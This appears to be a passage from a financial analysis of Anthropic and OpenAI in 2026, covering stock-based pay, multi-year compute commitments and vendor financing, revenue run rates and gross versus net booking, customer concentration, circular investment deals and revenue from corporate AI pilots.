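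The argument for counting stock pay as a cost is that existing shareholders bear it. Suppose Orrin, the invented company, is worth $100 billion and an early investor owns 10% of it. If Orrin pays its staff $3 billion in cash, the company is worth $97 billion and the investor's stake is worth $9.7 billion. If it instead gives them new shares that make up 3% of the company, the investor owns 9.7% of $100 billion, which is also $9.7 billion. The investor loses $300 million either way, but the adjusted result counts only the cash payment as a cost.

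Staff would want other compensation if they weren't given shares. If a company's share price falls, it has to issue many more shares or pay more cash to keep the same people, and this tends to happen when cash is hardest to raise. Many listed companies also spend cash buying back shares to limit dilution, so paying staff in shares eventually uses cash too.

Pay in shares should count as a cost when judging whether sales cover the cost of the business, because the engineers' work is as necessary as the chips. The worry about double counting applies to an investor working out what one share is worth, not to this question. Cash flow is a better measure of whether a company can pay its bills next year than the operating result, with or without share pay.

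The donation programme is a harder case. Anthropic doesn't need it to serve customers and could end it without losing sales, though it may help to attract staff who care about charity. Leaving the charge out gives a fairer picture of the third quarter if it does not recur, but if Anthropic keeps matching donations, the charge will be a regular cost to shareholders, much like pay in shares.

Anthropic made a profit of about 8% of revenue in both the second and third quarters of 2026, counting pay in shares as an expense but leaving out the donation charge. OpenAI lost more than its entire revenue whether or not pay in shares is counted.

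## Compute contracts and who carries the investment risk

A company's operating result includes only the compute it used during the period. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay for far more compute in later years. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $1.57 trillion of signed AI compute contracts at their maximum value, of which OpenAI signed $730 billion and Anthropic $672 billion. Some contracts can end early, but Anthropic owes much of its share even if it doesn't have enough customers to cover the cost.

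### Three ways to pay for compute

Suppose an AI company expects to need $40 billion of chips. It can buy them, lease them or promise to buy cloud services that run on them.

If the company buys the chips, it pays $40 billion at once and records the cost as depreciation, which is $8 billion a year over five years or $13.3 billion a year over three. If sales from the chips bring in $12 billion a year after all other costs, the company reports a yearly profit of $4 billion on the five-year schedule and a loss of $1.3 billion on the three-year one. Its cash is the same in both cases. If it chooses five years and the chips turn out to be worthless after three, it has to record the remaining $16 billion as a loss.

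If an AI company leases its chips, another company buys them and charges rent, say $10 billion a year for five years. The AI company avoids the $40 billion purchase price but pays $50 billion in total. Under American accounting rules, companies record most leases longer than a year on their balance sheets, but only once the equipment is ready to use.

The company could instead commit to spending $12 billion a year with a cloud provider, which supplies the buildings, power and staff as well as the chips. The company doesn't record the commitment on its balance sheet, and it records the cost as an expense on its income statement as the provider delivers the capacity.

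If customers need only half of this compute, the yearly cost is still $8 billion, $10 billion or $12 billion. The choice mainly affects who puts up the $40 billion and who has to find a use for the chips if the AI company can't pay.

### How long chips stay useful

Companies estimate the life of their own equipment, and investors have argued about those estimates since AI spending took off. Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years. He thought two or three years was realistic. Nvidia replied that its customers use four to six years because the chips last that long, and that older models were still busy. In 2025, Amazon cut the estimated life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development,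 while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half.

A chip can keep working long after it has lost most of its value. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a GB200 costs its owner $1.84 an hour. To match the cost per token of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, it would have to rent for about $1.23 an hour at ordinary speeds and $0.61 at high speeds. The owner would still run it at those prices if they covered power and upkeep, because it has already paid for the chip. So Nvidia may be right that chips stay in use for six years, and Burry may be right that equal yearly depreciation charges understate their early loss of value.

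For now, scarcity protects the owners of old chips. Anthropic paid well above its usual price for extra compute in the third quarter of 2026, which it probably would not have done if idle chips had been easy to find. Once supply catches up with demand, prices will be a better test of how long chips stay useful.

### What Anthropic has promised

In its prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Eight days later the company raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The payments are spread very unevenly over time.

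| Period | Commitments ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 – September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 – December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 – 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

Anthropic's total compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was $9.86 billion, or about $39 billion a year. Its commitments for the next twelve months are 1.8 times that rate. The total commitments include payments as late as 2045, which can't be for chips that exist today, and leases on facilities that have not yet opened, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

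The largest known contracts differ a good deal in how easily Anthropic can leave them. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) is the source for the end dates and exit terms of the contracts with the cloud companies and SpaceX.

| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | at least 121.3 | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
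| Amazon | at least 110.0 | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | 2029 | 90 days' notice, after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Chip lease arranged with Broadcom | 125.2 | Five-year term | Terms not public; a default can make much of the rent due at once |

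Anthropic's agreements with the three cloud companies set minimum spending "regardless of actual usage". If it spends less than the minimum, it owes Google and Amazon the difference, with some exceptions. Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so a late data centre also delays payment.

Of the $895.4 billion total, the part Anthropic can't cancel is probably between $442 billion and $682 billion. The lower figure is AIStockWire's count of contracts marked non-cancellable. The higher figure excludes $213.8 billion that Radar Digital reports is in agreements that Anthropic or its supplier can end, or that depend on conditions such as the supplier finding finance. The true figure is probably well below $682 billion, because the $213.8 billion evidently leaves out the SpaceX deal, which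 either side can end from 2027. SpaceX alone will charge about $3.1 billion a month, but only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due in the next twelve months.

But Anthropic could also end up paying more than the total it reports, which excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion it expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price. Including those payments brings its commitments to more than $1 trillion.

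Anthropic's capital expenditure was $482 million in the first half of 2026, about a twentieth of its compute spending. Capital expenditure may grow as the company buys chips to put in data centres that other companies run. Tully reports that chips and related equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, so Anthropic would be making most of the investment itself.

### OpenAI's commitments

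According to 龙, OpenAI told shareholders that at the end of 2025 it had promised cloud providers about $665 billion for compute up to 2030. Most of this commitment was off its balance sheet. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, reports that at the end of March the company had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities, and that its capital expenditure for the quarter was just $46 million.

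Two later figures are higher, but neither is a direct update. AIStockWire's November figure of $730 billion counts contracts at their upper limits. These contracts include $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and, after subtracting Anthropic's share, about $138 billion with Amazon. Most have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money OpenAI must pay.

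The other figure is OpenAI's July forecast that it would spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, which Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports from the Financial Times. In February OpenAI had told investors about $600 billion, though that figure may have covered fewer kinds of spending. OpenAI also cut its forecast of the cash it would use up over the same years, from $305 billion to $278 billion. Stan says planned spending could rise while that forecast fell because partners are paying for much of the construction. OpenAI will pay them back through its compute bills, some of which will come after 2030.

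OpenAI's compute commitments are larger relative to its revenue than Anthropic's are. If the roughly $50 billion of compute that OpenAI planned for 2026 all counts towards the $665 billion, about $154 billion a year remains for 2027 to 2030. That is nearly four times its third-quarter revenue rate of $40 billion a year. Anthropic's commitments of $117 billion a year are 1.7 times its revenue rate of $68 billion a year at the same date.

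### Cloud companies

A cloud company has to build the data centre and fill it with chips before its customer pays for the capacity. A contract gives the cloud company a right to payment but, as Zinner notes, doesn't guarantee the customer will have the money. If an AI company fails, its suppliers have to find other customers for the chips, probably at a lower price if AI companies in general are in trouble.

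Oracle looks the most exposed of the large suppliers, because OpenAI accounts for all of the roughly $300 billion in contracts that AIStockWire counts for it. OpenAI also accounts for most of Microsoft's similar total. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic are worth more on paper than Amazon's, but Anthropic could end them in the first half of 2027, leaving SpaceX with the data centres.

Some suppliers are also shareholders, so a failure would hurt them in both roles. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Amazon also bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares under an April agreement and still holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to it. Amazon can choose to recover those loans by paying Anthropic less under their other agreements, which gives it some protection.

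### Chipmakers that lend to their customers

Broadcom, which designs AI chips with Google, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash rent for chips. The notes could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion lease, and Broadcom may be able to convert them into Anthropic shares, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

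*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% for notes that Anthropic issues while in breach of the agreement. The interest is added to the debt each quarter instead of being paid in cash, so a 9% note issued to pay $1 billion of rent would grow to $1.56 billion after five years, and a 13% note would grow to $1.9 billion.

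This arrangement lets Anthropic use the chips now and pay later, when it expects to have more revenue. It helps less in a crisis, because if Anthropic defaults on certain payments, a large part of the lease can fall due immediately, and the company may not be able to use the notes to cover it. Anthropic has also had to deposit cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit.

In return, Broadcom gains a customer that it expects to be its biggest buyer of compute in 2027. But it would then depend on Anthropic for both new orders and repayment, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Broadcom's double role creates possible conflicts of interest.

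### Banks and private lenders

Broadcom has also found outside lenders to share the cost. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new company that will borrow money to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. The three banks are arranging senior loans, which have first claim on the equipment. Blackstone, a private investment firm, is providing junior loans, which are repaid only after the senior ones.

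Lenders are worried about how quickly the chips will lose value, and Broadcom has promised to support that value up to the amount of the senior loans, about $43.5 billion. Neither Broadcom nor the banks have published the terms, according to the Korean news report *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원* (황, 2026). Suppose the support works as a simple guarantee and Anthropic stops paying soon after the chips arrive. If the chips then sell for $30 billion, the senior lenders receive all of it, Broadcom pays them the remaining $13.5 billion, and the junior lenders lose their $19.5 billion.

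The guarantee is relevant to the argument about chip life because banks that were sure of the chips' resale value would not have needed one from the manufacturer. Under the guarantee, Broadcom makes its sale now but keeps much of the risk that the chips will lose value. The credit-rating agency Moody's has warned that Broadcom's financial risk could rise if it makes several such deals in a short time.

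Nvidia is trying to leave more of that judgement to lenders. In August it announced a plan with six financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion over time for AI infrastructure. Huang says the firms will assess the value of the equipment themselves.

### Shareholders and Google's conditions

Shareholders are last in line for repayment, so they bear the first losses. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its share sale in November, on top of about $131 billion it already had. Together, that would cover the next twelve months of commitments three times over, but less than half of what falls due by the end of 2030. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so once the money is gone, any further loss falls on suppliers and lenders.

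Google has promised Anthropic more money, with conditions that protect Google. It bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March, and Anthropic can request up to $20 billion more until the end of 2030. Google can postpone part of the money if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months falls below agreed targets. The remaining amount also falls by up to $10 billion if Google uses its right to buy shares alongside the public offering. Rijo puts the total that Google can tie to revenue at $30 billion, which probably includes the first $10 billion.

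The targets are secret, but Anthropic said it had always exceeded them. They matter most if growth stops, because Google could then hold back its money while Anthropic still owed Google the minimum payments for cloud services. But the $20 billion is only about 4% of Anthropic's commitments to the end of 2030, and losing it would matter less than the fall in revenue that caused the delay.

Amazon has offered up to $15 billion more on different terms. Anthropic gets it in $5 billion steps as compute capacity reaches agreed milestones, so a fall in revenue would not by itself stop the payments.

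### Cheap long contracts and expensive short ones

Short-term compute costs Anthropic more than compute under contracts lasting several years, and the extra money buys the right to stop.

Suppose a three-year contract for computing capacity costs $100 million a month, and the same capacity costs $150 million a month on short notice. The long contract costs $3.6 billion even if the company stops needing the capacity. Buying on short notice costs $5.4 billion if the company needs the capacity for all 36 months, $3.6 billion if it needs it for 24, and $1.8 billion if it needs it for 12. So the long contract is cheaper only if the company expects to need the capacity for more than 24 months.

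Anthropic's contract with SpaceX falls between the two, because either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Once the fixed periods end, Anthropic could leave by paying about $9.3 billion for the notice period. But SpaceX could also leave for a better price, and Anthropic could then lose a large part of its capacity within three months.

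A company can reduce the risk by signing long contracts only for demand it is fairly sure of and renting the rest short-term. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, EconoTimes reports. He therefore expected demand to exceed the plan about nine times out of ten. Planning this way would often leave Anthropic short of compute, and in the third quarter of 2026 about half of its compute spending was on short-term commitments.

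### How speculative the spending is

The argument that this spending is speculative starts with the gap between what the companies owe and what customers owe them. At the end of June, Anthropic's customers had committed to future purchases equal to only 15% of its own commitments for the twelve months from October. In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments and says it expects its growth rate to fall.

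OpenAI needs even more revenue from future customers. It forecasts revenue of $350 billion in 2030, up from about $36 billion in 2026, which requires growth of 77% a year. It also expects to use up $278 billion of cash by then. At the end of March it had just over $73 billion of cash and securities, so it will have to raise roughly $200 billion more even if the forecast is right.

The financing also concentrates the risk. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild told Reuters, in the report carried by KSL, that it felt like "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support it all. If either falls short, that would hit its shareholders, cloud suppliers, chipmakers and their lenders alike.

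The case that the spending follows existing demand is strongest for Anthropic. It signed many of its contracts in a hurry because of unexpected demand for its coding and office tools, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Its third-quarter revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. It was also renting $5 billion of compute at short notice, which it would not have done if it had already bought far too much.

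OpenAI also points to demand. In February it had more than nine million paying business users, and the number of people using its coding tool, Codex, each week had more than tripled in two months to 1.6 million. This is weaker evidence, because losses can grow with the number of users, and later that year OpenAI was spending more than two dollars for every dollar it earned.

Existing demand justifies much of what Anthropic owes in the next year. At its third-quarter rate, its revenue would be about $68 billion, nearly as much as the $71 billion of commitments, though it also has other costs to pay. From late 2027 it would need revenue of about $160 billion a year, 2.4 times its third-quarter rate, to cover commitments of $117 billion a year. This assumes its other costs, excluding share-based pay, stay at 27% of revenue. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, and three more quarters of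 growth at that rate would take it past $160 billion a year.

But a few more quarters of growth would not show whether the later commitments were wise, because half of Anthropic's total falls due after 2030. By then, customers may need much more compute, or better chips and smaller models may do the same work for much less money.

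## How AI revenue is counted and how much of it is investors' money

AI companies publish two kinds of revenue figure, run rate and recognised revenue, and when a company grows fast, the first can be twice the second. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, while its recognised revenue for the whole year was $4.585 billion. Both figures were correct, but neither shows how easily customers can leave or whether some of them were spending money that came from AI investors.

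### Run rate and recognised revenue

Anthropic often announces a run rate when it raises money or signs a large deal, according to the blogger Willison (2026). It multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column that Willison quoted. A company with $540 million of usage-based sales in 28 days and $165 million of monthly subscriptions would report $9.0 billion. Any 28-day period contains the same number of weekends, so the result doesn't vary with the number of weekends, as it would with calendar months.

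A run rate of $9 billion means sales of about $750 million a month, which Anthropic reached only in December. If its sales had grown steadily by 15.6% a month, they would have been about $150 million in January, and the year's total would have been the $4.6 billion Anthropic reported. If they had grown by 3% a month to the same $750 million, the year's total would have been $7.7 billion, and the run rate only 17% higher. The gap was proportionally wider in 2024, when Anthropic grew faster. Its run rate rose from $87 million in January to $1 billion in December, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026). Its revenue that year was $386 million, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

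The company reports its own run rates and no auditor checks them, so it helps to compare them with the revenue in the prospectus. The last column below uses figures from Patience and, for July, from Sacra.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Revenue × 4 | Reported run rate ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | 8.2 | 9 (end of December) |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 18.9 | 19 (March) |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 46.2 | 47 (May) |
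| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 67.8 | 65 (July) |

The two columns differ by about 10% at most, so Anthropic does not seem to have exaggerated its run rates. In June, Patience expected the gap between run rate and audited revenue to be the most discussed line of the prospectus. Nearly all of that gap comes from growth.

The $9 billion was far too low as a forecast, since Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the next nine months. But a run rate can also be too high, because it assumes that the latest month is typical. If a customer spends $50 million in one month to rewrite an old program and then stops, the formula turns that into $650 million a year. If sales of $750 million a month began to shrink by 10% a month, the next year would bring in $4.8 billion, a little more than half the run rate.

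### Sales through cloud companies

Customers can buy Anthropic's Claude models directly or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep part of the price. If the AI company books a cloud sale gross, it counts the customer's full payment as revenue and records the cloud company's share as an expense. If it books the sale net, it counts only what it receives as revenue.

Under accounting rules, how a company counts revenue from sales through a cloud provider depends on which of the two is the principal, meaning the company that controls the sale and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal when customers buy its models on Microsoft's cloud. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), said that two companies with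 the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and on what they argue to the regulator.

The first two columns of figures below assume that the cloud company keeps $20 of a $100 sale. The last column uses Patience's estimate that OpenAI receives about 20 cents of each dollar customers spend on its models through Microsoft.

| A $100 sale through a cloud company | Anthropic (gross) | The same sale booked net | OpenAI through Microsoft (net) |
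|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 | $20 |
| Cloud company's cut, as a marketing cost | $20 | – | – |
| Left to pay the AI company's other costs | $80 | $80 | $20 |

Anthropic has the same $80 to spend either way, but OpenAI receives less from its sale, presumably because Microsoft also pays to run the model.

Counting revenue net of the cloud providers' share would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%, according to a person familiar with its finances cited by Axios. On revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, that is $2 billion to $3.3 billion. If cloud providers keep 20% of each sale, roughly 30% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue comes through them.

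Gross booking might have made a difference of similar size to OpenAI's 2025 revenue. OpenAI received $303 million from Microsoft that year, according to audited accounts obtained by Zitron (2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*). If all of that was OpenAI's 20% share of sales on Microsoft's cloud, customers there spent about $1.5 billion, and booking those sales gross would have raised OpenAI's revenue from $13.1 billion to $14.3 billion.

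In September, Axios put annualised revenue at more than $65 billion for Anthropic and more than $40 billion for OpenAI. Counting Anthropic's revenue on a net basis would have cut its lead from $25 billion to between $19 billion and $21 billion, so most of the lead did not come from the difference in accounting.

### How firmly customers are bound

In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who pay for what they use, and the other 21% from subscriptions. Under the company's standard commercial terms, a customer can end the agreement without notice, but Anthropic has to give notice, according to ConductAtlas, a website that analyses such terms. Large buyers often negotiate their own contracts, but many of these also let them cut usage at short notice.

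Companies report sales that they have contracted but not yet delivered as "remaining performance obligations". According to Sacra, Anthropic's rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June 2026 to $13.8 billion at the end of September. Revenue grew faster, even though Anthropic offers discounts for minimum spending commitments. The obligations equalled 2.8 months of revenue at the second quarter's rate in June and 2.4 months at the third quarter's rate in September.

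Many companies buy from several AI sellers and move work between them as new models come out, so a seller can lose business without any customer cancelling. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its nine-month revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. It would lose that revenue if it fully enforced its rules and those customers didn't change their behaviour.

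Patience takes the large share of sales to businesses as a sign of "genuine stickiness", but that share alone is weak evidence when buyers are free to leave. Their spending so far is better evidence. Net revenue retention is this year's revenue from customers who were already buying a year ago, divided by what they paid then. At the end of September it was about 900%, so those customers as a group were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But their flexible contracts also let them cut spending quickly.

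### Anthropic's five largest customers

Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, about $550 million apiece, according to QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), which cites Reuters' account of the draft prospectus. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10%, and the five largest together accounted for about 25%, or $8.3 billion. The largest of the five therefore paid between $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion.

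Reliance on these buyers seems to be falling. The top five customers supplied 21% of third-quarter revenue, or $3.6 billion. If they were the same companies throughout, they must have paid about $4.8 billion in the first half, or 29% of that period's revenue.

Anthropic also has many other buyers. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to the end of September, and about 250 of them spent more than $10 million, according to Rijo. The 11,900 customers supplied 74% of the year's revenue. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, about $9.2 billion, or $230 each on average.

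Sacra doesn't name the five customers. Cape Fear Advisors noted before the prospectus came out that American accounting rules let a company report that one customer makes up a tenth of its sales without naming that customer. The five are probably not the cloud companies as resellers. If 30% to 50% of revenue comes through three clouds, at least one of them must account for 10% or more, and Anthropic would have had to count it as a customer above that threshold. Anthropic more likely counts the business that uses the model as the customer. Amazon or Google could still be among the five because of what they buy for their own products and staff.

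Some investors guessed that Anthropic's two large customers of 2025 were Cursor, a start-up that makes a coding tool, and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. QbitAI finds the guess plausible because both offered Claude to programmers. Both also offer models from Anthropic's rivals, and Cursor has built its own model on the open-weight Kimi K2.5, so either could send less work to Anthropic without losing users.

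If the guess is right, much of what Anthropic's largest customers paid it in 2025 came from programmers who paid Cursor and GitHub, and some came from Cursor's investors. The 12% figures alone don't show how much came from each, and the same problem applies to the five customers of 2026.

### Money that goes round in a circle

Critics of AI spending often point to deals in which a supplier buys shares in an AI company that then buys the supplier's chips or cloud services. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* reports that in April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

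These deals can inflate the supplier's revenue, but they don't directly increase the AI company's. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in Orrin, the hypothetical AI company, and Orrin spends the $10 billion on that company's cloud. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales that its own money paid for. Orrin's revenue doesn't change, because nobody has bought any more AI from it. Loans from suppliers work the same way, since they help an AI company buy compute.

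So critics are partly right that circular deals inflate demand for chips and cloud services. How much depends on how much of the AI company's bill its customers can pay. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, of which it owed Microsoft $17.2 billion. If revenue covered every cost in the same proportion, customers paid about $6.6 billion of the Microsoft bill and investors about $10.6 billion. Some of OpenAI's other costs were pay in shares rather than cash, so the investors' part was probably smaller, but it was still a large part of what Microsoft could report as sales to OpenAI.

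Anthropic also relied on investors' money in 2025. Its compute bill for the first nine months was $1.8 billion more than its revenue, so investors had to cover at least that much. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to Sacra. Anthropic still pays Amazon and Google, which still own part of it, but its customers now supply enough cash to cover its bills.

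Amazon's investments also cover only part of what it expects to sell to Anthropic and OpenAI. Its $33 billion for Anthropic is about a third of the $100 billion that Anthropic promised to spend with it, and the $50 billion it put into OpenAI in February is a little over a third of OpenAI's contracts with it. Anthropic and OpenAI have to get the rest from customers or other investors. If they can't, Amazon loses as both shareholder and supplier, so investing only to make its sales look bigger would be a great risk.

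Investment can increase AI sales indirectly, by letting a company charge less than it costs to run the whole business. OpenAI spent more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, based on the adjusted margin reported by the Wall Street Journal. Its subscribers pay with their own money, but some would leave or use it less if the price covered all of OpenAI's research. The existing figures can show how much AI companies sell to their own shareholders, but not how many subscribers would respond this way.

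### Investors who buy AI

OpenAI received $867 million in 2025 from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that is one of its largest shareholders. Together with the $303 million from Microsoft, that was 9% of OpenAI's revenue. Zitron does not report what SoftBank bought.

An investor can have a strong reason to make such purchases even if it has little use for the product. In the spring of 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about 37 times its annualized first-quarter revenue. If new investors had applied that multiple to all of its revenue, SoftBank's $867 million of purchases would have added $32 billion to the valuation. A shareholder with 10% of the company would have gained $3.2 billion on paper by spending $867 million. Large investors do not price a company so mechanically, though, and anyone who sees OpenAI's audited accounts can subtract these sales.

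Most of the Microsoft money probably doesn't belong in this category. If it is OpenAI's share of sales on Microsoft's cloud, it came from businesses that chose to use the models, and Microsoft only passed it on. In that case, SoftBank's purchases, which were 6.6% of OpenAI's revenue, are the only sales to these two shareholders that could have depended on their investment. SoftBank may have needed some of what it bought, since it owns many businesses that could use AI.

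Without any money from its investors SoftBank and Microsoft, OpenAI's 2025 revenue would have been $11.9 billion, still more than three times its 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion.

Anthropic's equivalent figures are less complete. Amazon and Google each accounted for at most 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, assuming it counts customers as described above, and the true shares may be much lower. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140% in *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), and said it would lower its score for the quality of Anthropic's revenue if the rate fell below 120% excluding Google and Amazon.

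The published figures allow a stricter test that excludes the five largest customers, whoever they are. If Anthropic calculates the 900% from quarterly sales, customers who paid it $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 paid about $12.4 billion in the same quarter a year later. Subtracting the five largest customers' payments from the later total leaves $8.9 billion, which is still 640% of the earlier figure. The calculation may be off if Anthropic defines retention differently, but 640% is so far above 120% that purchases by Google and Amazon can't be the main reason for the growth.

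### Start-ups that spend venture capital

The hardest money to trace comes from startups that build products on other companies' models. They raise venture capital, which is investment in private companies that may not make a profit for years, and spend part of it on tokens. The AI company counts these payments as ordinary revenue, and its accounts don't show where the customers got the money.

Suppose a start-up earns $500 million a year selling a coding tool to programmers. It pays an AI company $450 million for access to its models and spends $200 million on staff and other costs, so it loses $150 million, which its investors cover. Users' payments cover 77% of its costs. If that share applies equally to every cost, investors are paying about $100 million of the $450 million that the AI company receives.

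All $450 million of this usage meets a need, in the sense that programmers ask the model for code and get it. But the start-up charges too little to cover its costs. If its investors withdrew, it could raise prices, limit usage or switch to a cheaper model, and the model's owner might lose more or less than $100 million. The owner would lose all $450 million if the start-up closed and its users stopped using AI tools, and perhaps almost nothing if they moved to another tool that used the same model.

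Anthropic doesn't publish how much of its revenue comes from start-ups, so any estimate of how much comes from their investors rests on assumptions. Customers who spent at least $100,000 accounted for $26.1 billion of its revenue in the year to September 2026. If start-ups made up half of that and investors paid half of the start-ups' bills, about $6.5 billion, or 18% of Anthropic's revenue for the year, would have come from venture capital. If start-ups made up a fifth and investors paid a third of their bills, it would have been $1.7 billion, or 5%.

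The lower estimate seems closer to the truth, though the evidence is thin. Eight of the ten largest American companies are customers, according to Patience, and the consulting firm Deloitte has given more than 470,000 employees access to Claude, according to Sacra. Large, established companies like these don't need venture capital to pay for tokens. But one of the most likely candidates for Anthropic's largest accounts in 2025 was a start-up, and the $100,000 threshold leaves out small start-ups, some of which have no sales and pay for everything with investors' money.

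A collapse in venture funding for start-ups would probably cut Anthropic's sales by a larger percentage than OpenAI's. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and developers, while OpenAI gets much of its revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions, which people mostly pay for out of their own income. OpenAI, however, depends far more on investors to cover its costs.

Established companies can also cut back. They pay for AI with money from their own business, but some of that money comes from trial budgets that managers may not renew.

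## Revenue from pilots and experimental budgets

A pilot is a limited trial that a company runs before deciding whether to adopt an AI tool. Many companies pay for pilots from an experimental or "innovation" budget, money set aside for trying new technology and kept separate from departments' regular budgets. This spending is easy to cut because few people rely on the tools in their daily work yet. An AI company that earned a third of its revenue from these budgets would be much more exposed to such cuts than one that earned a twentieth, even if their income statements looked the same.

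### Trials and engineers' tools

A company's research and development costs can include everyday tools as well as trials, so customers' AI bills are not necessarily experimental just because people describe them as research spending.

Imagine a software company with 1,000 programmers. Its innovation team spends $100,000 testing whether a model can answer customers' letters, and its programmers use a coding agent every day, which costs $3 million a year. Accountants count the programmers' pay as research and development because the programmers build the company's products, and they usually count the coding agent the same way. The accounts could then show $3.1 million of AI spending under research and development, of which only $100,000 is experimental. The company could end the test without disrupting anyone, but cancelling the coding agent would force 1,000 people to change how they work.

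Coding tools account for a large part of business spending on AI. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, a market report by the venture firm Menlo Ventures, estimate that businesses spent $4.0 billion on them that year, up from $550 million a year earlier. They also found that half of developers used such tools daily. The previous edition, Menlo Ventures' *2024* (2024), put product, engineering and data science teams at 27% of spending on generative AI, the kind that produces text, code or images. Counting those teams' spending as experimental would therefore put about a quarter of the market in that category before including any pilots.

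The budget an expense comes from is only a rough guide to whether the spending is experimental. An engineering team can try out a new agent for a month on its ordinary budget, and an innovation budget may go on paying for a tool that hundreds of people use because no department has taken over the bill. The name executives give a project isn't conclusive either. *New data shows enterprise executives are strategically rebranding AI pilots in 2026* (Florez, 2026) reports that executives had become noticeably less willing to use the word "pilot", although the experiments continued.

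### How a pilot turns into revenue

Suppose ten insurers each try an agent that summarises claims, using $20,000 worth of tokens a month during the trial. Six then stop, three keep the agent only in the office that tested it, and one gives it to all its claims staff.

| After the trial | Insurers | Monthly revenue during the trial | Monthly revenue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 6 | $120,000 | $0 |
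| Stays small | 3 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Spreads | 1 | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| All | 10 | $200,000 | $460,000 |

During the trial, the AI company records $200,000 a month in revenue, a run rate of $2.4 million a year. Of that, $1.44 million comes from the six insurers that are about to leave. They are recorded the same way as the insurer that will soon spend 20 times as much, because revenue counts only usage to date. After the trial, revenue more than doubles, even though most of the pilots end and only one spreads.

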